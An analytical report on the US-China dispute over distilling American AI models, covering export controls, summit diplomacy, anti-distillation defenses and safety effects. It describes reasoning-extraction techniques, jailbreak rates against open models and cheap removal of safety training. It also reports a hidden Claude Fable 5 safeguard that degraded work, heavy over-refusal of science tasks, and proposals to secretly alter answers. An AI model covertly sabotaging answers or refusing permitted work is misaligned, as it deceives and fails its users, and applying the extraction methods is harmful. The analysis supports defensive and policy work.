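China can apply pressure more quietly by being slow to keep its promises. Its rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted there, said that China now carries out its side of a bargain "step by step". This gives Beijing something to withhold if Washington imposes new penalties. No public evidence links the slow shipments to the distillation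 dispute.

### The proposed export controls

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a license for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

The AI export bans described so far are fairly narrow. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of technology for using AI to write and alter malicious software. The draft lists other technologies as restricted rather than banned, including AI-assisted searches for security flaws, voiceprint recognition, and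 the design of AI chips that stack several pieces of silicon or pack them closely together.

The ministry's test for the restricted models is whether technology moves from China to another country. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) explains how this test would apply to the main ways of selling a model abroad.

| How a foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
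| API, website, app or online software service | Not covered |
| Lightweight version that runs on the customer's device | Not covered |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but eligible for automatic licensing |
| Installed on other computers abroad | Covered |
| New open-source release | Covered, but eligible for automatic licensing |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Not covered |

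DeepSeek could therefore keep selling API access to Americans without a license, and anyone who has downloaded R1 could keep using it. A new open-weight release containing restricted technology would need a license, which the ministry says companies could get almost as soon as they file. But the government would still learn of the release in advance and could later make approval harder.

Public comments on the draft controls closed on November 15, and the ministries did not appear to have published a final version by early December. But since October 16, the draft has required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including transfers they had already begun, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Transfers include sales of ownership, licenses for use abroad and changes of control.

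The proposal came five weeks after the September advisory but fits poorly as a response to it. If Beijing wanted to stop American companies from distilling Chinese models, it would restrict API access and open weights. The draft leaves API access alone and makes it easy to release open weights. The proposal also cannot have been retaliation for the DeepSeek ban or the trade-secret sanctions, because Washington announced those three days later.

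The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry notes that it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and that other major economies control similar technologies. The revision also covers solar and biomedical technology, which supports this account. But a routine revision can still be useful in a dispute. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, China added personalized recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

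Security is a more convincing motive than distillation. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that models like Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks, and several of the listed technologies concern hacking. Reuters reported in July that officials had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would go further than the October draft does.

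Beijing may also want to stop foreign buyers from getting Chinese technology by buying the companies that own it. In January 2026 the ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with the rules on technology exports. The new requirement to register changes of control would help the ministry catch such deals earlier.

### The AI dialogue and the summits

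Beijing has repeatedly proposed talks instead of sanctions. In its September statement, the ministry noted that Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, and offered "constructive and professional discussions". In October, while condemning the DeepSeek ban, it asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

Distillation looked likely to come up when Xi visited Washington in late September. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed the copying accusations among the disputes surrounding the visit, along with military risks and chip exports. The Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) said the leaders would likely discuss AI governance.

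According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the summit launched the dialogue but left the wider competition over technology unresolved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could help if one side mistook an AI accident for an attack. It is less suited to the distillation dispute, because resolving that would require the governments to agree on what counts as theft.

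Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American chip rule took effect. Trump said they had talked about AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together, while Trump opposed global regulation.

Neither government appears to have said publicly that the leaders discussed distillation at either summit. They may still have discussed it, since China's account of the November meeting also left out chip controls, the trade truce and rare earths, all of which the two countries were arguing about. If Reuters' account of the July contacts is correct, lower-level officials have discussed distillation.

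Both governments have a reason to keep the dispute from growing for now. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and they are expected to leave its extension until that meeting. Sanctions over distillation before the meeting would put the truce at risk, as would the countermeasures Beijing has promised in return.

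## Can AI companies stop distillation themselves?

American AI companies can make unauthorized distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably cannot end it while they sell access to their models, because the good answers customers pay for are also good training material. The companies try to work out who is asking, or to make the answers less useful for training without making them worse for other customers.

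| Defense | What the company does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying customers | Checks who is behind an account before selling access | The account holder may be a reseller |
| Spotting coordinated traffic | Looks for similar requests across many accounts | Honest businesses also send repetitive requests |
| Withholding reasoning | Hides the reasoning trace or shows a summary | Distillers still get the final answers |
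| Altering answers | Changes the text so that a student learns less from it | Honest customers may get the altered text too |
| Marking outputs | Plants a pattern that a student model will inherit | It can expose distillation but does not prevent it |
| Raising the cost | Limits, charges or bans accounts that keep trying | Some of those accounts are honest |

### Finding the distillers

In February, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes distillers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Such checks do little against a reseller that passes them and then sells access to someone else.

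Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts. In one example it published, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A single request like this looks like ordinary office work, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because a company that sells a data-analysis product may also send one template all day. But that company has no obvious reason to spread the requests over hundreds of accounts in different names.

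Anthropic can close any account it identifies as a distiller's. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that by October the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. Anthropic admitted in February that a new account replaces each banned one, so the speed of the bans matters more than their number. At the peak rate of Alibaba's alleged accounts, an account banned after two hours would yield about 70 exchanges, so a distiller would need more than 40,000 new accounts a day to sustain 3 million daily exchanges. A distiller could use each account more heavily, but that would make the traffic easier to notice.

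### Protecting the reasoning

Many of Anthropic's newer measures protect Claude's reasoning trace, which the company's own experiment suggests is more useful to a distiller than a summary. The API already returned the trace as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that because Claude can read the block, a user who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to print the reasoning in plain text.

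OpenAI described a similar problem in September. The people behind the campaign it disrupted had manipulated its models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database.

Anthropic's solution is to check that nobody has changed the conversation:

1. Claude reasons about a request, and the API returns the answer with the encrypted block.
2. The customer's software sends the block back with its next request, along with the earlier messages, the list of tools Claude may use and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).
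3. The API checks whether all of these match the originals.
4. If they don't, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to have it remove the block instead, in which case Claude answers without its earlier reasoning.

Many legitimate programs fail this check. A programming agent that works for hours may summarize old messages to save space, insert reminders or change its tools partway through. Removing the block keeps such a program running, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which the customer pays for. The company now offers ways to summarize a conversation and change tools without failing the check.

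Anthropic started the check with API accounts created on or after August 31, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The check covers those accounts on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and every account on the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic has also limited which models and accounts can use a block. Older models, which have weaker safeguards, cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. A distiller whose account Anthropic bans therefore can't simply continue the same conversations from another account. This rule also protects honest customers, who might otherwise reveal private information in the hidden reasoning when they share a transcript.

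### The classifier and its errors

Anthropic also uses a classifier, a program that labels requests as suspicious or acceptable, to catch attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It has blocked attempts disguised as other tasks, such as translating Claude's earlier reasoning into another language, according to 许.

The distillation classifier has two stages and presumably works much like an earlier system, which blocks attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the earlier system's design. A small model that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The small model can err on the side of flagging, because a flag leads only to a second check and not to a refusal. Anthropic adopted this design after a more accurate single-stage version increased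 computing costs by 50%.

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would normally mean that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 honest requests. The published accounts do not give the number of honest requests, so the number of errors can only be estimated. If there were 100 million honest requests a day, a rate of exactly 0.1% would mean 100,000 wrongly blocked requests daily.

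The share of blocked requests that come from honest customers also depends on how many distillers are still trying. The table assumes 100 million honest requests a day and a classifier that catches 90% of extraction attempts.

| Extraction attempts per day | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 2,700,000 | 100,000 | 4% |
| 300,000 | 270,000 | 100,000 | 27% |
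| 30,000 | 27,000 | 100,000 | 79% |

As the defenses drive distillers away, honest customers make up a growing share of the people they block. Even if the classifier's error rate stays just as low, most of its blocks could end up being mistakes.

A small error rate also adds up for customers who run agents. If errors fell at random, a job of 100 requests would have a 9.5% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. In practice, errors probably fall mostly on a few customers whose work resembles extraction, such as developers who ask Claude to explain how it reached an answer. Those customers would see many more errors than average, and most others almost none.

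Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits, and on September 24 Anthropic resumed charging for some blocked requests. It charges only in categories where it measures false positives below 0.1%, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a customer can still have to pay when the classifier blocks a legitimate request. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers unless they use stolen cards, as Anthropic alleges some do, so usage limits and bans are probably the stronger deterrent.

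### What fell by 90 to 99 percent

On October 12, Anthropic reported a fall in the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, based on what it calls "early evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This measure excludes ordinary answers, finished programs and grades, which are also useful for distillation.

The two ends of the range are also very different for a distiller. If Moonshot's alleged exchanges came to 230 billion tokens, the middle estimate, and all of them were reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 23 billion and a 99% cut 2.3 billion. A fine-tuning set the size of R1's would need less than 23 billion tokens but more than 2.3 billion.

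The figure is Anthropic's own estimate of extraction on its platform. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the number would also fall if distillers got better at hiding. The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that the defenses had at least some effect. But Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the full set of protections and does not know how long the results will last.

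Anthropic says the defenses also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Opus 4.8's list price of $25 per million output tokens, each trillion would bring in $25 million, though much of the traffic was probably input tokens, which are cheaper. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often have an incentive not to stop distillation. Defenses are expensive, and distillers are paying customers.

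### Altering answers in secret

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended a more aggressive defense, in which a company alters the answers it gives to suspected distillers. Doing this secretly helps because a distiller whose request fails knows at once that the company has noticed and can switch to another account. If the distiller instead gets subtly worse text, it may train on that text for weeks and may never find out why the new model performs poorly. Even the possibility of altered answers makes more work for distillers, because they have to check what they collect. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies already do this checking.

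Secrecy also makes mistakes worse. If Anthropic wrongly blocks a customer's request, the customer sees an error message and can complain, but a customer who unknowingly gets an altered answer may act on it. Some ordinary customers would be easy to mistake for distillers, because resellers mix their requests with distillation in the same accounts. A programmer who bought cheap access to Claude through such an account could get worse code without having distilled anything.

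The harm depends on what the company alters. Rewriting a reasoning trace while leaving the final answer correct would do little damage to most customers, but inserting errors into a program or a medical explanation could hurt people uninvolved in the dispute.

Customers complained in June about a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not clearly disclosed to users. Anthropic apologized and made it visible. The safeguard seems to have affected work on machine learning in general rather than distillation in particular. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that customers could see. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5 hidden details* reports that the system told the user about the switch.

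*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the models, says the hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organizations, but argues that these figures understate the harm. If a large share of customers worry that Claude may be sabotaging their work, they will suspect it every time an answer about machine learning looks odd. The commentary argues that openly switching ten times as many queries to Opus 4.8 would be far less harmful. This argument applies at least as strongly to altered answers, because researchers who get a bad result need to know whether their idea failed or the model's answer was deliberately weakened.

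Even visible safeguards can complicate research. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, often because it flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the system switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task and recorded the change in a separate log. The evaluators could use this log to compare the tasks that Fable completed alone with those that Opus had partly answered. If the company had secretly altered the answers, the evaluators would have attributed all the results to Fable.

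A company could compromise by announcing that it sometimes alters answers without saying which ones. Distillers would still have to check every answer, but so would honest customers, which is hard to accept from a service they pay for.

### Testing altered answers

Researchers have tried to alter answers in ways that hurt a student model but not a customer. An early method, antidistillation sampling, changes which tokens the teacher picks as it writes its reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that the leading methods of this kind also made the teacher much worse, which made them impractical. In its alternative, the teacher reasons normally and a language model then rewrites the reasoning. This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. Stronger students lost more, apparently because they were better at learning the corrupted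 patterns. That would be useful against Chinese companies, whose models are already strong.

Defenses against distillation can make a model's reasoning incoherent even when its final answers are correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases in which antidistillation sampling produced the right answer to a school mathematics problem after reasoning that contained meaningless tokens or sudden changes of language. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this problem, which matters to customers who want to follow the reasoning. The researchers conclude that a test must also measure whether people can read and use the reasoning trace.

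Such obvious damage also weakens the defense, because a distiller who can spot altered traces can leave them out of the training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore also aims to make the alterations hard to detect. Its altered traces still made student models worse than unaltered ones did. However, better-hidden alterations are also harder for honest customers to notice.

These studies usually measure the student's accuracy immediately after distillation. Javaheri's team found that reinforcement learning can undo some defenses, so a large fall in accuracy may be only temporary.

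### Marking answers

Companies could also plant a faint statistical pattern in the wording of answers without changing their meaning. For example, when several words would work equally well, the model could slightly favor some of them according to a secret rule. No single answer would reveal the pattern, but a student model trained on thousands of answers might inherit it, and the company that owns the teacher model could then test for it. This would not stop the training, but it would provide direct evidence that a company had trained on the answers, which Anthropic's account logs do not.

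Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defenses against six ways of extracting a model's abilities. They used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 7 billion as the student. For each set of answers that a defense had altered or marked, they trained one student on that set and another on unprotected answers to the same questions. The training method was also the same, so they could attribute any difference between the two students to the defense.

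They refused to combine the results into a single score, because the defenses have different purposes.

| Type of defense | Number tested | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious requests | 3 | Separating extraction from ordinary use |
| Altering answers | 3 | A weaker student |
| Marking answers | 3 | A pattern that the owner can find in the student |
| Checking a finished model's origin | 1 | Telling copies from unrelated models |

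A good watermark can provide evidence that a student model was trained on another model's outputs, without making the student any less capable. A defense that does make the student much less capable may leave no evidence of where its training data came from. If a company reports only that its defense "works", readers can't tell whether it helps detect distillation or makes the resulting model worse.

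How well the defenses worked depended on the extraction method, so success against one method does not guarantee protection against another. The researchers also rewrote marked answers before training a student model on them. Weakening the marks this way could also leave the student with less of the capability the distiller wanted.

Most of the experiments used 1,000 requests and the largest used 10,000, far fewer than the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A larger collection would give a mark more chances to show up in the student model, but it would also give the distiller more data for finding and removing the mark. The results for small student models don't show which effect would be stronger.

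### Why the traffic moves

OpenAI published its own measures on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Like Anthropic, it protects individual requests and investigates whole campaigns. It trains its models to resist extraction and uses classifiers to check their inputs and outputs. According to O'Shei, one classifier scans the instructions a model sends to outside software, in case the model has copied its reasoning into them. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it, much as Anthropic's can.

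In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

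If attempts succeed independently, an attacker needs an average of about two attempts per success at a 54% success rate and 500 at 0.2%. That is a large improvement, but software can easily make 500 attempts, so the low rate protects OpenAI mainly if it also detects and stops accounts that keep trying. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. OpenAI's results can't be ranked against Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured how often test attacks succeeded, while Anthropic estimated how much real distillers extracted.

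O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise agents. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so people may take longer to notice a mistake if it is hidden. A summary would help, but it could leave out the step that went wrong.

Google faced the same choice earlier, when Gemini showed users its full reasoning. Google soon hid the reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Researchers also lost access to these traces, which they had used in prominent early work. Google does not appear to have published before-and-after figures, as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

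A distiller who can no longer get useful answers from Claude can try Gemini or GPT. Anthropic warned in October that attackers would move to models with weaker protection, and urged other developers and the platforms that host models to build defenses too. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models fits that warning. Anthropic's defenses may therefore have reduced distillation of Claude much more than distillation overall.

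The companies can limit this by sharing information about suspicious accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do. If a ban at one company led the others to check for the same payment details and network addresses, a distiller would have to replace much more than one account. But a mistake could then shut an honest customer out of several services. The Frontier Model Forum also recognizes the difficulty of discouraging unauthorized distillation without discouraging the authorized kind.

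Cooperation cannot protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it without an account. At most, defenses can deny a distiller the advantage of learning from the best closed model instead of the best model still available. That advantage shrinks whenever another company, including a Chinese one, releases a strong open-weight model.

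## Is unauthorized distillation a danger to the public or a commercial grievance?

The American accusers describe unauthorized distillation as a threat to security as well as to business. Anthropic argued in February that models built this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the risk multiplies if the developer publishes the weights. The argument combines four claims:

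1. Distillation passes dangerous skills from the teacher model to the student.
2. The teacher's safeguards don't pass to the student along with the skills.
3. The student's developer adds few safeguards of its own.
4. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the model.

Each claim has evidence behind it. But Chinese models seem to have weak safeguards mainly because of their developers' choices, and anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, no matter how its developer trained it. Distillation probably adds to the danger mostly by making capable open-weight models available sooner.

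### Dangerous skills

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two models on a hazardous skill. Anthropic similarly reported in September, without giving figures, that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Several of Kaunismaa's co-authors work at Anthropic, so the two findings are not fully independent.

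The most specific allegation is against Z.AI. Anthropic says that before Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, its researchers turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. They allegedly had another American company's best model solve the challenges, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose these two models after giving up on Fable, because they judged the two models' safeguards to be weaker.

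Anthropic was well placed to see the grading, since the requests to Opus would have contained the other model's solutions. But it does not name the other company, and it has not shown that the solutions ended up in GLM-5.3's training data. Z.AI credits all of GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Both accounts could be true, since capture-the-flag challenges can be used as reinforcement learning environments.

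The security argument is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's claim in April that distilled models fall short of the original, because a weaker copy is also less dangerous. Lebovic replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), that the claim was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills. On the hardest tasks, official tests support Kratsios. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser-flaw test later given to Kimi K3, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. But a model much weaker than Mythos can still help an attacker.

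### Do refusals survive distillation?

A distiller cannot copy the classifiers and account checks that surround Claude, because they run on Anthropic's servers. A student model could learn Claude's refusals, which are text like any other answer. But a distiller who collects programming answers will see few refusals and has little reason to keep them.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model only on the answers of Meditron, a medical model, then tested both models and the original Llama with 50 harmful requests. The trained Llama (the student) gave unsafe answers to 43 of them, Meditron (the teacher) to 33, and the original Llama to 23. The training made Llama less safe, but Meditron is a poor stand-in for Claude because it answered two thirds of the harmful requests itself. *DART* (2026), which studied questions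 about demographic groups, also found that the student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

Neither result shows that learning from a teacher was the cause. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful comparison of three small models, each trained on the same harmless instructions, once with a larger teacher's probabilities and once without a teacher. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with on two safety tests.

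| Student | Safety test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Further training made every student more compliant, with or without a teacher. Distillation was clearly worse than training without a teacher in two of the six comparisons and about the same in the other four. When the researchers left out of the training examples the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, the distilled Gemma complied with 19.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 51.4%. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, and a developer who wants a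 safe model has to check and repair its refusals afterward.

A developer can even use distillation to do this. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a student that learned safety behavior from a teacher steered to refuse almost everything, yet did not learn to refuse harmless requests. But *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that training students on a teacher's refusals raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing borderline refusals from the data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it.

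The American company CTGT tested whether a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs picks up its censorship. It trained an OpenAI open-weight model for finance tasks on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses politically sensitive questions or answers them in China's favor, according to Semafor. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, reports that the OpenAI model answered political questions as it had before the training. If so, a model that learns programming from Claude probably doesn't pick up Claude's refusals about weapons either.

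### What Chinese developers add

Independent tests have found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of Chinese models. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that its safeguards were brittle. When the UK AISI / CAISI team tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

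GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. CAISI found that it refused most malicious cyber requests, even under a public jailbreak. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though still many more than American ones. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Those tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and security professionals do the same work legitimately. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.AI may use in its online service, but left the American models' filters on. This fairly tests what a person can do with the downloaded weights, but it may understate the safeguards in Z.AI's service.

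Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.AI also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

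That training did not hold up well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic, which published the work, competes with the model's developer, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 point in the same direction.

Chinese developers can train models to refuse requests when their government requires it. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, cites a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* in which Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of politically sensitive questions and Western models refused at most 3%. The Chinese companies must have added these refusals themselves, whatever they took from American models. Users may be able to get around the refusals too, but the refusals show where the developers put their effort. With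 similar effort, the companies could presumably have made their models more likely to refuse requests to build cyberattacks.

### After the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the refusals, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from AISI, the British government's testing institute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama model for under $200. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but fewer than 100 training examples can reverse these protections, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

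These facts apply to every open-weight model. Even if Moonshot had copied Claude's refusals perfectly, a criminal could still have removed them from Kimi K3, just as from Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b. The objection to missing safeguards is therefore mostly an objection to publishing the weights of dangerous models, and it would apply equally to a Chinese model trained without any answers from American models.

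Distillation can still make the problem worse by making such models available sooner. AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders use that interval to prepare. Anthropic gave trusted organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If distillation shortens the interval by even a month or two, some flaws will still be unfixed when attackers get similar tools. Nobody has measured how much of the narrowing is due to distillation. Nathan Lambert, quoted by traeai, called GLM-5.3 "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". If that proliferation is inevitable, distillation affects only its timing.

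Open weights also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital or a bank can run GLM-5.3 on its own machines to look for flaws in its code without sending that code to anyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting such models misses the real weakness, because customers have also removed safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them through an API. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can switch off fine-tuning or close an account, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once people have downloaded it.

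Chinese military use is a separate concern. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation's finding of dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Whether a model was trained to refuse harmful requests matters less here, because an army that runs the model itself can remove the refusals. The concern depends instead on how capable the model is, and so on how much distillation contributed to that capability.

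### Who gains

The accusers have a lot of money at stake. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chinese models are not always cheaper for the same work. NIST's earlier evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. But Axios reported that American customers are increasingly choosing the cheaper models.

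Most of the alleged distillation also aimed at commercially valuable skills such as programming. The cyber campaign attributed to Z.AI is the clearest case of a company seeking a dangerous skill, but all of the exchanges attributed to Z.AI make up less than 2% of the roughly 190 million that Anthropic counted. Anthropic responds that general reasoning improves performance at nearly everything, including dangerous tasks. This is plausible, but by that reasoning almost any transfer of ability would be a security threat.

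Anthropic's conduct does not look purely commercial either. It sold Mythos Preview only to selected customers when it could have sold it widely, and it objected to GLM-5.3's weak safeguards as a danger in their own right. Lambert was more skeptical of the company's language, saying that calling distillation an "attack" fits Anthropic's geopolitical branding, according to a summary of Lambert and Raschka's February podcast, *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat* (2026).

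AI companies' positions on open weights largely follow their business interests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favoring closed models at the frontier, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favoring open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Hugging Face hosts open models for download. OpenAI's position is mixed, since it has also released open weights. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Axios in July that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration. On August 17, after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, he publicly warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

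American start-ups and researchers have the most to lose from a broad crackdown, and nearly 200 start-ups have urged Washington to avoid one. A company that has a model's weights can adapt the model to its own work, keep its data private and be sure the model won't change or disappear. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety research, including work by AISI's own staff. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that officials prepare to act as capabilities grew. Open-weight models have since become much better at cyberattacks, so that conclusion should be reconsidered, whether or not the models were distilled.

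### The argument over chip controls

Anthropic says that it has consistently supported export controls on AI chips, and it uses distillation to defend them. It argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so doesn't prove that clever engineering can overcome a shortage of chips. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too.

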